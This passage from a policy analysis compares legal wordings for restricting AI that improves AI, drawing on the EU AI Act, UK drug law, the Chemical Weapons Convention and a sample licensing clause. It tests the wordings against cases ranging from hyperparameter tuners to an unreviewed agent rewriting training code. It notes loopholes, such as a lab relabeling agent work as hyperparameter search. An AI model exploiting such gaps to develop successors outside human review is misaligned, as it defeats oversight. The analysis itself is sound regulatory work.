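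The Commission's other examples are more modest, such as models that speed up weather simulations or share out satellite bandwidth. It also limits the exclusion to systems that adjust themselves to compute more efficiently, rather than to change how they make decisions. But elsewhere the guidelines count "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make software AI, so an engineer could find support for either answer.

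The Commission treats many years of use as one sign that a system falls outside the definition, which makes AutoML's long record legally relevant. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objects in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that length of use should be irrelevant. It also argues that logistic regression, which the Commission names as an established method, remains AI when an authority uses it to decide who gets public benefits. The objection to length of use is sound when age is the only evidence for exempting a method, but random search has other evidence in its favor.

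The law firm Linklaters writes in *EU* that the guidelines "leave plenty of grey" but doubts that this matters much in practice. Most of the Act's duties apply only to certain uses, such as high-risk ones, so a tuner that counts as AI usually faces no obligations. A ban on AI improving AI would not be limited to certain uses, so an engineer whose work met its definition would have to stop. The ban also could not copy the exclusion for research and development that the Council added in November 2021, because research and development is what it would restrict.

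It is too early to know how well the functional definition will last. The first two AI Act cases to reach the EU's top court concern Article 86, not the definition (Smith, 2026, *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*). Legislators amended the Act in 2026, and it will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

US experience suggests that definitions last longer when they refer to effects. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia et al., 2026) traces the main legal definitions of AI through later bills. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, drafters revised definitions that were based on what AI systems can do, to make sure they covered the new models. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill first introduced in 2019, covers automated systems used in important decisions, whatever the technology, and its definition needed no update.

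### Drugs and chemical weapons

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 combines a broad ban with a list of exemptions. Previously, the government banned recreational drugs by naming them or their chemical families, and manufacturers kept altering the molecules to produce new "legal highs". The Act bans the supply of any substance that affects mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That description also fits coffee and alcohol, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, tobacco, food, medicines and drugs already controlled under older law.

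The ban ended most open sales. A Home Office review in 2018 found that hundreds of shops had closed or stopped selling these drugs, but that street dealers had taken over part of the trade. Both halves of the definition led to disputes in court. Several people accused of selling nitrous oxide (laughing gas) argued that it was an exempt medicine, and some trials collapsed in 2017. The Court of Appeal then ruled that canisters sold for recreation were not medicines, even though hospitals used the same gas.

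The broad ban did not settle the status of "poppers", which act on blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly. The government's scientific advisers concluded in 2016 that the ban did not cover them. Two years later, an appeal ruling on nitrous oxide held that indirect effects count, which made the status of poppers uncertain again. In 2023 the government added nitrous oxide to the older list of controlled drugs, so the broad ban had not removed the need to name particular substances.

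The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses lists differently, treating toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes, such as industry or medicine, and held in types and quantities that fit those purposes. *Fundamental Provisions*, from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, explains that the limit on types and quantities protects against false claims about intent. For example, a factory can't justify holding a thousand tonnes of a nerve-agent precursor just by declaring that it is for research.

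The Chemical Weapons Convention lists particular chemicals in three schedules, but only to identify which ones inspectors should monitor. The schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the treaty text reproduced by the Parliament of Canada. A chemical intended as a weapon is therefore illegal whether or not it is listed (WFUNA, *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide*, 2025).

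This arrangement has worked well over time. The nerve agent used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, was not on any schedule, but using it still violated the treaty. In 2019, governments added that family of chemicals so inspectors could monitor it, the first change to the schedules since the treaty began. When a list only directs inspections, letting it go out of date weakens monitoring but doesn't narrow the ban.

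A test of intent would restrain AI labs no more than the Wassenaar test of use and permission would. The test of types and quantities applies better to AI, because a regulator can measure how much computation a search uses and examine what it can change without guessing at anyone's motives.

### Five cases under each wording

Three hypothetical cases help compare the sample rules. In the first, an engineer uses a Gaussian-process tuner, DARTS and PBT on small photo classifiers. In the second, a university repeats the 2021 experiment with ten self-trained optimizers. In the third, a leading lab has a language-model agent rewrite the training code for the lab's next model, and nobody reviews the individual changes.

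The right result depends on what the rule is for. If the aim is to stop AI from taking over the work of building more capable AI, the three photo searches should go ahead and the agent should need a license. The optimizers are a matter of judgment, but here the right result is to allow them and require reports on the gain from each round. Banning them therefore counts as a false positive, and leaving them without any oversight counts as a false negative.

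| Case | Right result | Exempt list | Narrow function | Agency schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process tuner | Allow | Correct | Correct | Correct once listed |
| DARTS | Allow | Correct | Possibly wrongly caught | Correct once listed |
| PBT | Allow | Possibly wrongly caught | Possibly wrongly caught | Correct once listed |
| Self-trained optimizers | Allow with reports | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught or wrongly missed | Wrongly caught until the agency acts |
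| Agent rewriting training code | Require a license | Wrongly missed if the lab's label succeeds | Wrongly missed if one approval covers the run | Correct |

Population-based training (PBT) is hard to classify under a list of exempt techniques because it tunes hyperparameters but also copies weights. Lawmakers could exempt it by name, but a list written in 2016 would have left it out because Jaderberg and colleagues published it in 2017. Any ban with listed exemptions also prohibits new harmless methods until someone amends the list.

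Listing exempt techniques also gives labs a reason to relabel their work. The lab can argue that its agent is doing hyperparameter search because it varies a training program to improve a validation score. Narayanan's joke about "glorified hyperparameter search" would then be a legal defense. Judges could look past the label in the laughing-gas ruling because the sellers' purpose was plainly recreational, but a lab uses a tuner and an agent for the same purpose, to get a better model. Lawmakers could exclude the agent by defining hyperparameter search as a choice among values that people listed beforehand. But that definition would then determine what is exempt, and the name on the list would add very little.

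The narrow function avoids this problem but depends on the word "successor". On a literal reading, the blended network in DARTS designs its successor, because its scores decide what the final network contains. In PBT, one classifier's weights are copied into another, which could also count as its successor. How the definition applies to the ten optimizers again depends on whether "system" means the group.

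What counts as human approval is as unclear here as in the Beijing statement. If one approval covers a whole run, DARTS and PBT are legal, but so is the agent. If each change needs approval, the agent is banned, along with any DARTS or PBT run that the word "successor" covers. An engineer can't tell which reading a court will choose. Cautious companies would probably stop harmless work while bolder ones carried on. An American court can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair notice.

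The agency schedule allows nothing until the agency lists it, so it correctly bans the agent from the first day. But it also bans the photo tuner until the first schedule appears. An agency could list the older methods quickly, but it would need much longer to judge something like the self-trained optimizers, and the university would have to wait.

### Who may change the schedule

An agency can fix a bad entry on the list faster than a legislature can, if it has the legal power. In 2024, the US Supreme Court narrowed one source of that power. Its decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended Chevron deference, under which courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means.

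The Supreme Court accepted that a statute may expressly authorize an agency to define a term or fill in details. Judges then check whether the agency stayed within its authority and gave good reasons. Cavello and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude in their handbook that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies.

If a statute bans "AI that improves AI" without defining the phrase, and the agency decides that population-based training is covered, a company can sue, and the court does not have to defer to the agency's reading. If the statute instead lets the agency add methods to the ban or remove them based on whether it finds that they let AI take over model development, the company has to show that the finding was unreasonable or outside the agency's power. American drug law works somewhat like this. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld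 a law that let the attorney general ban new drugs temporarily. But courts expect especially clear authority for rules of great economic importance, which would probably include one that could halt a frontier lab's work.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by MIRI, goes further than most national laws could. It would let the agency's director-general change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the executive council approved it. Special permission for training runs above the limits, for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, would need two-thirds of the council. The draft therefore makes it easier to tighten the rules than to grant this kind of exemption, which suits its drafters' view of the danger but also means that a mistaken restriction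 could take effect immediately.

The draft's research division would answer researchers' questions about where the boundaries lie, a service that could work with any of the sample rules. An engineer unsure about PBT could ask before starting, but the answer would help only if it came quickly and the agency were bound by it.

### A sample clause

A rule can also avoid naming techniques or defining what counts as an AI. The following clause is an illustration with placeholder numbers, and no one has proposed it.

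> (1) No one may use the results of an automated search to train a model with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP without a license, unless the search met conditions (a) and (b).
>
> (a) People specified the search space in advance, meaning the settings and components that the search could choose and the limits on each, and the search could not write or edit code.
>
> (b) People set the score that decided which candidates to keep, and the search could not change that score or the software that computed it.
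>
> (2) If the score measured a general ability, such as predicting text, the developer must report the search space, the score and the results of each round before the training in (1) begins.
>
> (3) An automated search is a process in which software proposes changes to a model or its training, tests them, and keeps those that score best.
>
> (4) The agency may lower the number in (1) by up to two-thirds each year, to offset measured gains in training efficiency.

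The Gaussian-process tuner, DARTS and PBT all remain legal on photo classifiers, because nobody uses their results to train a model of that size. If a frontier lab used them, the tuner and DARTS would meet both conditions, and the lab would only have to report the search. PBT would need one adjustment. Multiplying a learning rate by 1.2 in each of 20 rounds raises it

$$1.2^{20} \approx 38$$

times, so the developer would have to set a maximum in advance to meet condition (a).

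The agent fails condition (a) because it edits code. The lab can't avoid this by calling the agent a hyperparameter search, since the clause never uses that term. Running the agent on a tiny model first doesn't help either, because the duty falls on whoever uses the result in a large training run. This also closes part of the recipe loophole, since a lab would have to report any data-mixture search that met both conditions, even if the search used little compute.

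The clause handles the self-trained optimizers badly. The university could repeat the 2021 experiment without telling anyone, which the table counts as a case the clause wrongly misses. Legislators could require a report whenever the product of a search helps to run the next round, whatever its size. Condition (a) would also be weaker than it looks if a lab used such an optimizer at frontier scale. People could specify every weight in the optimizer and limit each one, but a large enough network can represent almost any update rule, so permission to search over its weights could be nearly as broad as permission to write code.

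The definition of a search is also too narrow in one respect and too broad in another. It excludes an agent that writes one new training program without testing alternatives. That spares ordinary coding assistants, as Rushing would want, but it would also spare a very capable model that got the design right on the first attempt. Some automatic tuners, however, generate many versions of a low-level routine and keep the fastest. Because they write code, the clause would require a license for a kind of tool that engineers used before AlphaEvolve. An agency could exempt such tools by name if the statute gave it that power.

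The power in (4) has a limit and a stated reason, which should make it easier to defend in an American court. If the agency used it fully, the threshold would fall from $10^{25}$ FLOP to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ after one year and $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ after two, matching the rate of progress Scher and colleagues assume. If progress were much faster, the agency would have to go back to the legislature for more power.
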